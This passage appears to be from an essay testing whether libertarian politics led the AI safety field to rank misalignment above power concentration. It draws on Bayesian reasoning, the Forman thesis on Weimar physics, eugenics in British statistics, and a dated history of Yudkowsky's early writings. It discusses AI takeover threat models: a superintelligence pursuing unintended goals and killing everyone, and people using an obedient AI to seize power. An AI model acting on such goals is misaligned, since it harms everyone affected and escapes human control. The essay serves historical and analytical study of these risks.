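The reader then hears the political explanation and concludes that there was a 0.7 chance that politics fixed the verdict, so that the community would have put misalignment first whatever the facts, and a 0.3 chance that the verdict followed the evidence. The probability of the verdict is now 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.94 if misalignment is the larger risk, and 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.76 if it is not. The reader's credence that misalignment is the larger risk becomes 0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.76), or about 0.55, so the reader has lost most of the confidence gained from the community's verdict.

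A reader who was certain that politics fixed the verdict would expect the community to put misalignment first with probability 1 whether or not that was right, so the reader's credence would return to 0.5. It would fall below 0.5 only if the community were anti-reliable, meaning more likely to put misalignment first when that was wrong than when it was right. For example, if those probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, the verdict would lower the reader's credence to 0.2. The claim that politics fixed the verdict doesn't imply that the community is anti-reliable.

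Suppose the reader then works through one of the arguments for misalignment, without relying on the community, and finds evidence that is three times as likely if misalignment is the larger risk as if it is not. This triples the odds and raises the credence from 0.55 to about 0.79.

| Chance that politics fixed the verdict | Credence from the verdict alone | Credence after also checking the argument |
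|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

At a chance of 0.7, the political explanation lowers confidence by 0.25 for a reader who only defers, and by about half as much for a reader who has also checked the argument. The figures in the last column are a little too high, because they treat the argument and the verdict as separate pieces of evidence. If the community based its verdict only on that same argument, the verdict adds no evidence for a reader who has checked it, and the figure should be 0.75 in every row. The column also assumes that politics did not determine which arguments people wrote down for the reader to check.

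The result also depends on which risk politics would have led the community to put first. The table assumes that this would always have been misalignment, but libertarian founders could easily have feared a government with AI more than the AI itself. If there was a 0.7 chance that politics fixed the verdict, but it was as likely to put power concentration first as misalignment, the two probabilities become 0.59 and 0.41, and the reader's credence is 0.59 instead of 0.55. A political explanation that would have fitted either ranking therefore weakens the field's verdict less than one that predicts the ranking the field chose.

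## Earlier attempts to explain science by politics

In 1931 the Soviet physicist Boris Hessen traced Newton's *Principia* to the economic and technical needs of Newton's time. Historians have since tried to explain more recent science by the politics or culture of the people who produced it, and other historians have checked their work in detail. Both groups used the kinds of evidence that critics of AI safety would need, such as dated writings and comparisons with other communities. Philosophers and sociologists argued about what such an explanation would show if it succeeded.

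### Social causes and good reasons

The sociologist Karl Mannheim worked out much of the theory behind such explanations in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929). He thought that what people can see of a society depends on their place in it, and gave the example of a peasant's son who moves to the city. After some years there, the son recognises the way of thinking he took for granted at home as "rural", an outlook that suits one way of life. Mannheim thought that discovering the social position behind an opinion gives people a reason to suspect that it is partial, but doesn't prove it false, and that they still have to discuss the question itself. He exempted mathematics and natural science from this kind of explanation, since nobody can tell from "2 × 2 = 4" who did the sum.

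In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a distinction that seemed to protect science more generally. The context of discovery is how someone came up with an idea, and the context of justification is the reasoning that supports it. According to a well-known story, the chemist August Kekulé thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accepted the ring because it fitted what they knew about benzene's reactions, and the dream has no bearing on that. Someone accused of the genetic fallacy is usually being accused of confusing these two contexts.

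David Bloor, a sociologist at Edinburgh, thought Mannheim was wrong to exempt science. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) he complained that sociologists explained only scientists' mistakes, as if being correct were enough to explain a belief. Freedman (2005) lists the four rules of Bloor's "Strong Programme" as causality, impartiality, symmetry and reflexivity. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, study both true and false beliefs, explain both by the same kinds of cause, and apply the same rules to sociology. Under the symmetry rule, a historian who uses money and politics to explain why tobacco companies denied that smoking causes cancer should also ask what training, funding and institutions led epidemiologists to believe that it does.

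Bloor has explained his own school in this way. In an interview with Briatte (2007), he recalled that David Edge, who made the appointments at Edinburgh, was a radio astronomer by training and probably picked people who shared his interest in causes. Bloor evidently did not mean this as a reason to doubt the Strong Programme. As Freedman notes, the programme is "exclusively descriptive" and its purpose is to explain why people believe what they do.

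The philosopher Larry Laudan defended nearly the opposite rule in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He thought sociologists should bring in social causes only where a scientist's reasons don't explain the belief. If an astronomer in 1700 had good evidence that the planets move in ellipses and believed it, the evidence explains the belief. The historian should look for causes such as religion or professional jealousy if a colleague with the same evidence refused to believe it.

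Bloor's side replied that evidence alone can't explain why the first astronomer was convinced, because the second saw the same evidence. People learn from teachers and colleagues what counts as good evidence, and that learning has social causes. Laudan's rule also requires historians to decide which beliefs were reasonable before they look for causes, so they may judge past beliefs by today's opinions.

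In a later exchange with Bloor, Laudan accepted that true and false theories may need the same kinds of explanation, because scientists usually can't tell at the time which are true. He denied that the same is true of reasonable and unreasonable beliefs, because someone who weighs the evidence reaches a belief by a different process from someone who ignores it. Laudan seems right. If standards of evidence are social, as Bloor held, then explaining a belief by the good reasons for it is already a social explanation, so Bloor has less to object to.

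Under Bloor's rule, a political explanation is not in itself a criticism. If libertarian politics led AI safety to put misalignment first, some other social cause would have led a wiser field to the correct ranking. The critic still has to show that libertarian politics was a bad guide. Under Laudan's rule, a political explanation does imply a criticism, but only because the critic must first show that the founders' reasons fail to explain their ranking. To do that, the critic has to examine the arguments about AI, which critics sometimes hope a political explanation will let them avoid.

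Laudan also noticed that scientists have to decide which ideas are worth working on before anyone knows which are true. He called this the context of pursuit, and neither of Reichenbach's contexts covers it. A scientist may sensibly pursue even an idea they think is unlikely to be true, if its truth would matter enough. A field's priorities are largely decisions of this kind, and politics can influence them more easily than it can influence the result of an experiment.

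### Genealogy as criticism

A genealogy is a history of a belief or practice, and philosophers often use one to attack or defend its subject. Queloz argues in *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons* that the genetic fallacy lies in arguing from irrelevant facts about origins, and that some facts about origins are relevant. Catholic bishops claim spiritual authority through an unbroken succession from the Apostles, and a democratic decision has authority because people voted for it. A historian who showed that the succession had been broken, or that someone had rigged the vote, would undermine that authority without committing any fallacy.

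Scientists rarely claim authority from their founders in this way. But some people defend liberalism as the outcome of a long advance of reason, and Queloz observes that a historian could undermine that defence by showing that liberalism prevailed for other reasons. The same argument could be used against a scientific field that cites its own consensus as evidence. A genealogy can also remind people that others have thought differently, so that they examine something they had taken for granted.

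According to Queloz, Ward (2010) takes a more modest view, that reasoning from origins is inductive and helps correct prejudice. Such reasoning can cast doubt on a justification that comes from a particular source, but can't conclusively undermine it. How strong the doubt should be depends on how good the history is.

### Causality in Weimar Germany

In classical physics, anyone who knew a system's exact state and the laws it obeys could in principle predict everything it would do. Quantum mechanics, developed in 1925 and 1926, gives only the probability of an event such as an atom emitting light in the next second. Most physicists came to regard this as a basic fact about nature, and so gave up what they called the principle of causality.

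The historian Paul Forman argued in 1971 that many German physicists had wanted to give up causality before quantum mechanics was developed, for reasons that had little to do with atomic physics. His study, which appeared in Portuguese in 1983 as *A Cultura de Weimar, a Causalidade e a Teoria Quântica, 1918-1927*, begins with the physicists' loss of prestige. In June 1918, when Germany still expected to win the war, the mathematician Felix Klein spoke to industrialists and officials about the great future of the exact sciences, and a minister announced 300,000 marks for a mathematics institute at Göttingen. Göttingen got the institute only ten years later, with American money.

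After the defeat, educated Germans turned to a romantic "philosophy of life" that prized intuition over analysis. Oswald Spengler's bestseller *The Decline of the West* made "causality" a byword for everything dead and mechanical in science. In Forman's model, scientists with high prestige can ignore the culture around them, but those who have lost prestige will change their public image, and sometimes their doctrines, to regain it.

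Dates were Forman's main evidence. The mathematician Hermann Weyl came out against causality in August 1920 without mentioning Planck's quantum of action, and cited quantum theory in support only that autumn. Richard von Mises, who worked on mechanics, told an audience in Dresden in February 1920 that science aims at causal explanation. When he republished the lecture in September 1921, he added an appendix, heavily influenced by Spengler, in which he said that physics would have to change its whole way of explaining things. Walter Schottky and Walther Nernst made similar declarations that year. Forman counts Reichenbach, who went on to separate discovery from justification, among the later converts.

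These statements came before quantum mechanics, so it can't have caused them. But some physicists in Vienna had doubted causality even earlier. *Causality, realism and the two strands of Boltzmann's legacy* (Stöltzner, 2003) traces a tradition of "Vienna Indeterminism" to Ludwig Boltzmann's lectures on the theory of gases in the 1890s. A gas presses steadily on its container although its molecules move haphazardly, and in the same way any law that looks exact might be the average of many chance events. *Vienna Indeterminism II* (Stöltzner, 2002) uses this tradition to explain how von Mises could take indeterminism seriously before quantum mechanics existed.

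Forman had noticed the difficulty in the case of Franz Exner, a Viennese physicist who published his rejection of causality in 1919, at seventy. He found almost no philosophy of life in Exner's lectures and accepted that the ideas might be much older. Given the Viennese tradition, it seems less likely that von Mises was surrendering to Spengler, though the tradition doesn't explain why he was still praising causal explanation in February 1920. Forman has not conceded the point, and his research proposal for 2021–22, *An Empirico-Critical Examination of "Vienna Indeterminism"*, set out to contest the rival account.

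In 1984, P. Kraft and P. Kroes raised a different problem about dates. According to *Forman Thesis and the Reception of Quantum Mechanics* (2012), they objected that physicists did not routinely connect quanta with the failure of causality until after 1927, and that Forman had read the connection back into earlier years. This makes it harder to treat the speeches of 1920 and 1921 as preparation for quantum mechanics. It also helps Forman a little, because if the speakers weren't thinking about quanta, puzzles about quanta are less likely to have persuaded them.

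**Comparisons with other countries** gave Forman better support. In a later paper he found that British physicists faced less hostility to science than German physicists and were less committed to giving up causality, while Americans were mostly indifferent to the question. *Revisiting the Forman Thesis* (Kojevnikov 2022) adds the Soviet Union, where Marxists held causality sacrosanct. Abram Joffe, the leading manager of Soviet physics, told a political gathering that quantum mechanics was statistical but causal, that nobody could picture it, and that its particles had lost their individuality. German-speaking physicists, describing the same equations, had been telling their own public that the theory broke with causality, could be grasped intuitively and preserved individuality.

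Culture clearly affected what physicists said about quantum mechanics in public, but British and American physicists also accepted the theory, so physicists did not need to live in Weimar Germany to find it convincing. Kojevnikov argues that culture sometimes influenced the theories themselves, since Soviet theorists drew on collectivist ideas when they invented models in which many particles act together. Those models became part of the standard physics of solids, so their political origin did not discredit them.

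The comparison with countries that hadn't lost the war is also imperfect. In a letter to Niels Bohr shortly after the war, Paul Ehrenfest described a strong reaction against rationalism among people who worked in technology and industry, and predicted that "mystical" students would soon be complaining about their rational professors. Both men lived in countries that had stayed neutral, Ehrenfest in the Netherlands and Bohr in Denmark. If the mood had spread that far, defeat can't fully explain it, and countries that weren't defeated are a poor test of defeat's effects.

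Forman also compared the politics of individual physicists. Those readiest to drop causality, such as Nernst, Weyl and Max Born, tended to be progressive by the standards of German professors, while its defenders tended to be conservatives, and some were reactionaries. He named thirteen people and admitted that Einstein and von Mises did not fit. Yet Carson, Kojevnikov and Trischler (2011), in *The Forman Thesis*, summarise his findings almost the other way round, with the defenders of causality often on the side of the progressive forces that supported the republic. With so few people and such loose labels, it is easy to find either pattern. Forman himself concluded that his social model couldn't be the whole truth, and that the explanation also had to include personality and individual biography.

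John Hendry's 1980 reply to Forman focused mainly on reasons inside physics. He accepted that physicists knew about the hostility to causality and that it influenced their attitudes. But he denied that many of them had given causality up, and he thought there were "strong internal reasons" for giving it up. He also argued that anyone who wants to know whether culture changed the content of physics should read the technical papers and private letters, not speeches to general audiences.

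The physicists conformed less in their technical work than in their speeches. In 1924 Bohr and two colleagues proposed that energy is conserved only on average over many atomic events. Erwin Schrödinger welcomed the idea, while Wolfgang Pauli called it a "reactionary Copenhagen Putsch", and an experiment soon refuted it. Schrödinger and Pauli then switched sides. Schrödinger had publicly opposed causality in 1922, but after he developed wave mechanics in 1926 he wrote that he no longer liked to think of individual events as absolutely random. Pauli, who had been prepared to "pay any price" to keep probability out of the basic laws, became a lifelong supporter of the statistical interpretation once he had contributed to it. German culture had hardly changed meanwhile, but each man now had his own work to defend.

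Hendry's argument also has a gap, because physicists may have had good reasons to reject causality without being persuaded by them. Kojevnikov points out that critics who deny any outside influence still have to explain why physicists turned against causality just when the public did. The reasons internal to physics were also less conclusive than they seemed, since David Bohm and John Bell later helped convince physicists that quantum mechanics allows causal interpretations too.

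Bell knew Forman's work, and Carson and colleagues think it may have encouraged him to challenge the orthodox view. If so, Forman's history gave a physicist one more reason to re-examine something most of his colleagues considered settled, even though it didn't show that nature is causal. Ward says such arguments can have this effect.

Opinions of the Forman thesis today depend on which claim people have in mind. Forman (2022), in *The Reception of the Forman Thesis in Modernity and Postmodernity*, still maintains that the postwar mood led physicists to "ardently hope for, actively search for, and willingly embrace" a theory without causality, but acknowledges that few historians agree. Kojevnikov says that historians now accept, almost without argument, the general lesson that local culture affects scientific knowledge. There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that culture influenced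 how Germans interpreted quantum mechanics than for the claim that culture produced the theory.

### Eugenics and British statistics

Modern statistics has closer ties to eugenics than Gebru and Torres allege AI safety has. Francis Galton, who developed correlation and regression, campaigned for eugenics, and in 1911 his follower Karl Pearson became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics in London. R. A. Fisher, who laid much of the foundation of modern statistical theory, was a committed eugenicist.

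The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied all three, first in a doctoral thesis, *Development of statistical theory in Britain, 1865-1925*, and then in a 1981 book. He claimed that eugenics "did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content". Galton is his clearest case. Astronomers had treated variation in their measurements as error and tried to eliminate it. Galton studied variation itself, because he wanted to know how people differ and how far they pass on their differences.

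MacKenzie's most detailed example is a dispute between Pearson and his former assistant George Udny Yule about how to measure association in a table with two rows and two columns. Suppose teachers rate 600 pairs of brothers as above or below average in ability. These figures are invented:

| | Second brother above | Second brother below |
|---|---|---|
| First brother above | 200 | 100 |
| First brother below | 100 | 200 |

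Yule's measure, Q, multiplies the two numbers on each diagonal and compares the products. Here, Q is (200 × 200 − 100 × 100) ÷ (200 × 200 + 100 × 100) = 0.6. It would be 0 if the brothers' ratings were unrelated, and it requires no assumption about what underlies the categories.

Pearson assumed that ability varies continuously, like height, that the brothers' abilities together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to two quantities), and that the teachers had only divided ability at a cutoff. His "tetrachoric" coefficient is the correlation r between the brothers' abilities that would produce the observed table. When the cutoff is at the average, the share of pairs with both brothers above it is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). In this table the share is one third, so r is 0.5. A third measure, the ordinary correlation with each brother scored as 1 or 0, gives 0.33.

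Both answers are mathematically sound, but they suit different purposes. Pearson had found correlations of about 0.5 between siblings for physical traits such as height. His coefficient put the teachers' ratings on the same scale, and when these also came out at about 0.5, he concluded that people inherit mental ability as strongly as build. Eugenicists badly wanted that conclusion, but brothers also share a home and often a school, which could also help explain the correlation. Yule, who had no comparable commitment to eugenics, remarked that people who have died of smallpox are all equally dead. He thought it absurd to assume a hidden continuous scale behind every pair of categories.

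MacKenzie suggested that differing social interests had caused and sustained the quarrel. Pearson's words give this some support. In a 1912 lecture, reproduced in the course slides *Statistics and eugenics*, he said that showing that Darwinism applies to human beings had for many years been "the raison d'etre of my statistical work". Pearson also had firm political views before he turned to statistics in the 1890s, which is also consistent with MacKenzie's suggestion.

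It would fit equally well if each man preferred the measure that suited his data. Pearson had spent years measuring bodies, which vary continuously, while Yule had worked on subjects such as poor relief, where a person either receives help or doesn't. Since an interest in heredity led Pearson to both eugenics and his measurements, comparing the two men can't separate these explanations. MacKenzie would have needed statisticians who worked on continuous traits and had no interest in eugenics, or eugenicists who worked only with categories.

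The historian M. Eileen Magnello found some separation between Pearson's statistics and Galton's eugenics, even in how the two men organised their work. The data for one of Pearson's studies of schoolchildren took five years to collect and another two to prepare for analysis. Pearson thought this too slow for what Galton wanted from his Eugenics Record Office, and had the impression that Galton did not want a purely statistical treatment of his problems. But the separation can't have been very great, since Pearson agreed to take charge of the office soon afterwards.

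Fisher was harder for MacKenzie to explain. In *Hereditary Genius*, a review of MacKenzie's 1981 book, the geneticist Edwards points out that MacKenzie himself looked outside eugenics to explain most of what was new in Fisher's theory. MacKenzie did think eugenics had drawn Fisher into statistics, because little in his mathematics degree would have done so. Edwards replies that Fisher was already spending his school mathematics prizes on books by Darwin and other naturalists, and thinks Fisher's eugenics grew out of his science. But Fisher was writing about heredity as an undergraduate and had by then read widely on matters relevant to eugenics. His interests in science and eugenics developed so close together that their order is little evidence of which caused the other.

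Edwards also describes a mistake of Galton's. Galton reasoned that since judges were all men and came from families that averaged five children, a judge must have 2½ sisters and only 1½ brothers on average. In fact a judge's four siblings are about as likely to be brothers as sisters. Because Galton had found the families through their sons, he should have left the judges out of the count. Historians who choose scientists to study because their politics seem to match their science will likewise find more matches than they would in science as a whole.

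None of this casts doubt on the theorems. *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a committee of statistical societies had recently retired an award named after Fisher, and says that his methods work perfectly well without his racism. *The "Correlation" Between Statistics and Eugenics*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, finds the separation less complete, with remnants of eugenics in correlation itself and in related measures of association.

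The blog post is right about the mathematics, but the essay may still be right about some of the ways people use it. Epstein (2010), in *History and the Critique of Social Concepts*, argues that many genealogies do commit the genetic fallacy when they attack a claim, but that a genealogy can be a good way to criticise a concept, which may be poor even if nobody has used it to say anything false. Pearson's coefficient is a correct answer to a question about an assumed continuous scale. Someone who knows why Pearson wanted that scale has a reason to check whether it exists before using the coefficient on vaccination or school ratings.

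## What the founders wrote and when their views changed

Forman's best evidence about the German physicists was the dates of their speeches, some of which came before the physics that might have justified them. Yudkowsky's writings allow a similar test. He was posting to the Extropians' list at seventeen, the archived messages are dated, and in 2008 he published a series of essays about the mistakes of his youth. If his politics made him fear misaligned AI, he should have held those politics before the fear began, and they should help explain why it began when it did.

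### Earlier warnings about machines

Both threat models are older than the founders. In a lecture around 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that once machines could think, people should expect them to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* in 1960 that anyone who uses a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that machines might become clever enough to improve themselves. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's idea of self-improvement in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

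Wiener was at least as worried about labour and power as about misalignment. In 1949 he warned Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union, that automatic factories would put huge numbers of people out of work. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he discussed a French friar's fear of a machine that could govern whole societies. Wiener thought such a machine would be helpless by itself, and that the real danger was a person or group using it to control everyone else. He therefore ranked power concentration first in 1950, ten years before he wrote one of the best early statements of misalignment. He was not a libertarian, since he thought automation called for a society based on something other than buying and selling. People evidently don't need to share the founders' politics to take misalignment seriously, but this doesn't explain why the founders' field ranked it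 first.

Yudkowsky came to the subject through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligence greater than their own, and named human extinction as one possible result. He also repeated a remark by Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), that governments with this technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. In a 1998 post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky described reading a paragraph of Vinge's in a library book and thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

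### The race to build superintelligence

Yudkowsky at first planned to work on making superintelligence arrive sooner. In *Sites* (1996), a message to the Extropians, he announced a web page with an interim answer to the question of life's meaning: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

He reconstructed his argument for this in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of the 2008 essays. If life has no meaning, nothing anyone does matters, so that possibility can't count for or against any plan. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to agree on it for thousands of years, and the best course is to build a mind clever enough to find it. His answer to the objection that such a mind might kill everyone was that either killing everyone would be right, or nothing was right and building the machine was no worse than not building it. The argument overlooks the possibility that a mind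 could be extremely capable and not be moved by what people call "right".

By 2000 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to threaten human survival. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he proposed building a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before a war fought with nanotechnology could destroy humanity. He wanted supporters to resist any attempt to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed. He thought the project might have to move to Australia or even China.

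In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) openly traced his movement to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", which would replace the state entirely with markets, and that in turn to libertarian science fiction. He thought nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a short world war, yet he opposed banning or regulating it. He argued that a ban would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that fear of one technology would spread to others, including AI.

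So his hostility to government came before his fear of AI, as the libertarian version of the political explanation predicts. But for several years he was hostile to government while believing that AI was more likely than anything else to save everyone.

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky had also already rejected the idea that the first group to build a superintelligence would rule the world, arguing that forces so powerful would not notice ideological differences between humans. He gave a fuller reason on the Extropians' list on 13 March 2000, writing that "you can't coerce a sufficiently advanced mind", even by writing its code. He called an AI's motives "a coinflip", meaning that it might be nice or might wipe people out. If programmers can't decide what a superintelligence wants, they can't use it to seize power. This reasoning was wrong by his own later standards, but it rested on a theory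 about minds, not on trust in companies.

The message is better evidence of what Yudkowsky believed at the start of 2000 than the *Principles*, which he revised in April 2001. Some passages in the revised text discuss "Friendly AI", his name for an AI that would reliably benefit people, so not all of the text can reflect his earlier views.

### An argument about who would rule

Yudkowsky expected that a superintelligence would have to act as a "Sysop" (system operator), controlling technology closely enough to stop people from harming each other and otherwise letting them do as they liked. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post, includes a first-hand recollection of him presenting the idea to five people at a conference in about 2001.

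Other Extropians objected on libertarian grounds. D. den Otter, who hoped to become superhuman himself by copying his mind into a computer, thought nobody should be completely at another being's mercy and asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He compared the plan to a government putting a chip in every citizen to correct bad behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that transhumanists distrust governments because of their bad record, which he blamed on humans having evolved to be corruptible, and that an AI need not share this flaw. He added, "Screw personal independence and all such slogans," because he thought what mattered was being rational.

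The argument went on for nearly two years. In September 2000 Alex Future Bokov proposed relying on a network of cooperating people instead of one AI, and Yudkowsky doubted that the network would always be benevolent. In March 2001, in a thread titled "Sysop vs. Liberty", Yudkowsky said that people could leave the Sysop's territory and that a friendly superintelligence would drop the arrangement if it proved unnecessary. In August another member defended the Sysop as a stable background feature of future life, like electricity or government. By December Yudkowsky called the Sysop scenario "a *prediction*, not a *decision*".

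On this list, libertarian principles made people worry about concentrated power, and Yudkowsky had to argue against those principles to defend his plan. That weakens the critics' claim that libertarianism hid the problem from the founders. But his distrust of government did affect his thinking. He told den Otter that nobody's safety could depend on a human judge or on any process made up of humans. If no human institution can be trusted with that much power, handing it to a machine looks attractive, and the outcome then depends on the machine's goals. This is the best evidence in the early writings that politics influenced his priorities, and it suggests the influence was a libertarian wish to be rid of politics rather than a libertarian trust in big companies.

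### From hope to fear

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky dated his first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Those people would have a reason to oppose his project, and he hated the thought of people fighting over superintelligence. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, was probably one of them. Yudkowsky didn't want to take Atkins's money for something Atkins might regret, so he started working out how to give an AI a morality to fall back on. His work on misalignment therefore began with a question about what the people who build an AI owe everyone else.

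By June 2001 Yudkowsky had written a nearly book-length treatment, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), in which he warned that the harm from failure had no upper limit. He discussed an AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. But he still treated friendliness mainly as a precaution, and the institute still meant to start programming as soon as it had the money.

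Yudkowsky's views changed decisively when he began to think of intelligence as an "optimization process", meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says he got the idea from a science fiction story he was writing, about a physical effect that forced certain events to happen. Human planning also produces narrow results, and so does evolution, which has no desires. Comparing the three, he saw that such a process could aim at any outcome at all. He now thought his 1997 AI design would have filled the universe with tools that nobody would ever use. The idea's origin in a story has no bearing on whether he was right, just as Kekulé's dream of a snake has no bearing on whether benzene is a ring.

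This account fits the older documents, except that Yudkowsky already thought before 2002 that an AI might kill everyone. He had given it even odds in March 2000. In the *Principles* he had even called extinction by a superior mind a goal humanity could share, since dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age. In 2002 he stopped believing that a superintelligence would have a good reason if it killed people.

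These memoirs are an imprecise guide to when Yudkowsky's views changed. He admitted that he was unsure of the order of events, let alone the years, that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he couldn't stand to read his old writing. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* puts the final break in late 2002, but *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, the index to the same essays, puts it in 2003. A message of his from 9 December 2002 could therefore have come before or after the break.

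Yudkowsky wrote the essays to teach readers to give up mistakes quickly. An author with that aim will remember arguments that changed his mind more readily than friends, donors or political loyalties that did, so his silence about a political cause is weak evidence that there was none. The essays are more trustworthy where they embarrass him. In *Raised in Technophilia*, for example, he described recognising the danger of nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998 and then finding a new reason to continue with exactly the plan he already had. He also quoted his father's saying that today's regulators would have banned cars to protect saddle makers. The same example appears in the *Principles*, so he didn't invent this part of his childhood later to suit the story.

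### What happened to his politics

Yudkowsky reversed his opinion of AI but hardly changed his opinion of government. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalled that when he dropped the assumption that AI was safe in 2001, he simply went through his old arguments against government control again. *Creating Friendly AI* has minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (agreeing not to develop a technology) in its list of policies. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) complained of Yudkowsky's "contempt for government regulation" and asked whether the institute planned to take over the world before governments could react.

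Later writings are similar. In The Dish's *Human Nature Politics* (2011), Yudkowsky said the idea of reconfiguring people's brains frightened him because the job would go to the system that banned marijuana and allowed tobacco. Caplan (2017) published an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that the Left is wrong to hold markets to the standards it applies to human beings.

Something that stayed the same can't by itself explain why Yudkowsky changed his mind in about 2002 and not in 1997. It might still have been a necessary condition, as oxygen is for a fire, and it probably influenced what he did about the danger. He looked for donors and tried to solve the problem privately, whereas a founder with more faith in government might have gone to Washington.

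By 2008, one of Yudkowsky's political opinions had changed. He still thought government would do nothing sensible about Friendly AI, but his old hopes for science and private industry now seemed "equally wrongheaded" to him. He worried that companies would build an AI they couldn't control, not that they would use one to rule. Even so, this is hard to reconcile with the picture of a libertarian who sees no harm in a successful firm.

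The transhumanist version gets the order of events right, since Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about superintelligence for years before he feared it. But it doesn't explain why he changed his mind either, because he kept his transhumanist hopes after he lost confidence in superintelligence.

### Power concentration in texts from 2002 to 2008

Once Yudkowsky believed that programmers could determine an AI's goals, his old reason for dismissing power concentration no longer applied, because people who can give a superintelligence good goals can also give it selfish ones. He and Bostrom both noticed this quickly.

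In a 2002 paper, "Existential Risks", Bostrom sorted disasters into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and include a badly programmed superintelligence. In "crunches", humanity survives but never reaches its technological potential, perhaps because a misguided world government stops progress. "Shrieks" are futures in which advanced technology does arrive but achieves only a small part of the good it could. He included a repressive global regime among the shrieks, and suggested that a small group might set one up by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals. Another shriek was a takeover by someone who had copied their mind into a computer, which is roughly what den Otter had hoped to do. ("Whimpers" are slower declines.)

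Bostrom returned to the subject in 2003, in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". He gave two ways a superintelligence might fail to care about humanity in general. The first he mentioned was that its makers might build it to serve only themselves, and the second was that well-meaning programmers might make a mistake.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a way to keep programmers from giving an AI their own values. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and act where those wishes agreed. He said he wanted, among other things, to "avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind" and to give people no reason to fight over who built the AI. An encyclopedia article, also called *Coherent extrapolated volition*, attributes to Yudkowsky and Bostrom the point that limiting the programmers' influence makes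 it less tempting to be the first to build the AI. Hibbard, in *SIAI CV critique*, objected that the institute was still imagining a "final" state for humanity. In December 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that good programmers do not give an AI their own favourite ideas, "like libertarianism or socialism".

The proposal shows that he took the problem seriously, but it would restrain only programmers who chose to use it. It would not stop a president or chief executive from ordering them to build something else.

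Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection Bostrom edited with Ćirković. He separated technical failure, where an AI doesn't work as its makers intended, from philosophical failure, where it does work as intended but their idea of a good world is wrong. His example of philosophical failure was the idealists who first promoted communism without foreseeing what it would lead to.

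Bryan Caplan, an economist and a much more thorough libertarian than Yudkowsky, wrote the chapter on totalitarianism. He observed that past totalitarian states weakened when new leaders lost faith in the system and when citizens could see freer countries next door. Better surveillance and longer lives for dictators could remove the problem of succession, and a world government would have no neighbours. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for another thousand.

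Caplan's chapter is hard to reconcile with the idea that libertarians overlooked power concentration, because he was the book's most committed libertarian and the author who wrote about it at length. He was also unconvinced about the danger from AI. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, he agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he later bet him that AI would not have destroyed the world by 2030.

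Between 2002 and 2008 the founders named power concentration as a danger, and Yudkowsky designed an AI partly to avoid it. But the field did neglect the problem in the sense that nobody built a research programme around the laws and institutions that might prevent it. An explanation of this neglect has to account for why people who had seen the danger did so little work on it.

### The argument that alignment comes first

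People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if terrorists built a superintelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he answered that they would fail to make it do what they wanted, just as well-meaning academics would, and that everyone would die in either case. He would worry about academics and companies first because they were far more likely to build one first. He added that thinking about terrorists gave people an excuse to go back to arguing about politics, which he considered unproductive even though it felt productive.

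The core argument is that nobody can seize power with an AI that does not obey. A dictator who switches on a misaligned superintelligence loses control of it along with everyone else. Until someone solves alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the intended goals, it makes little difference who owns the AI. A socialist can accept this argument as easily as a libertarian. But the remark about politics suggests that Yudkowsky was glad to have a reason to put politics aside.

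The usual reply is that solving alignment would then make seizures of power possible. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence obeys its makers, that everyone dies if it doesn't, and that if it does, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone uses it to take over. The risk from misalignment is 50 per cent and the risk from power concentration is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent. If research raises the chance of obedience to 90 per cent, the risk from misalignment falls to 10 per cent and the risk from power concentration rises to 18 per cent.

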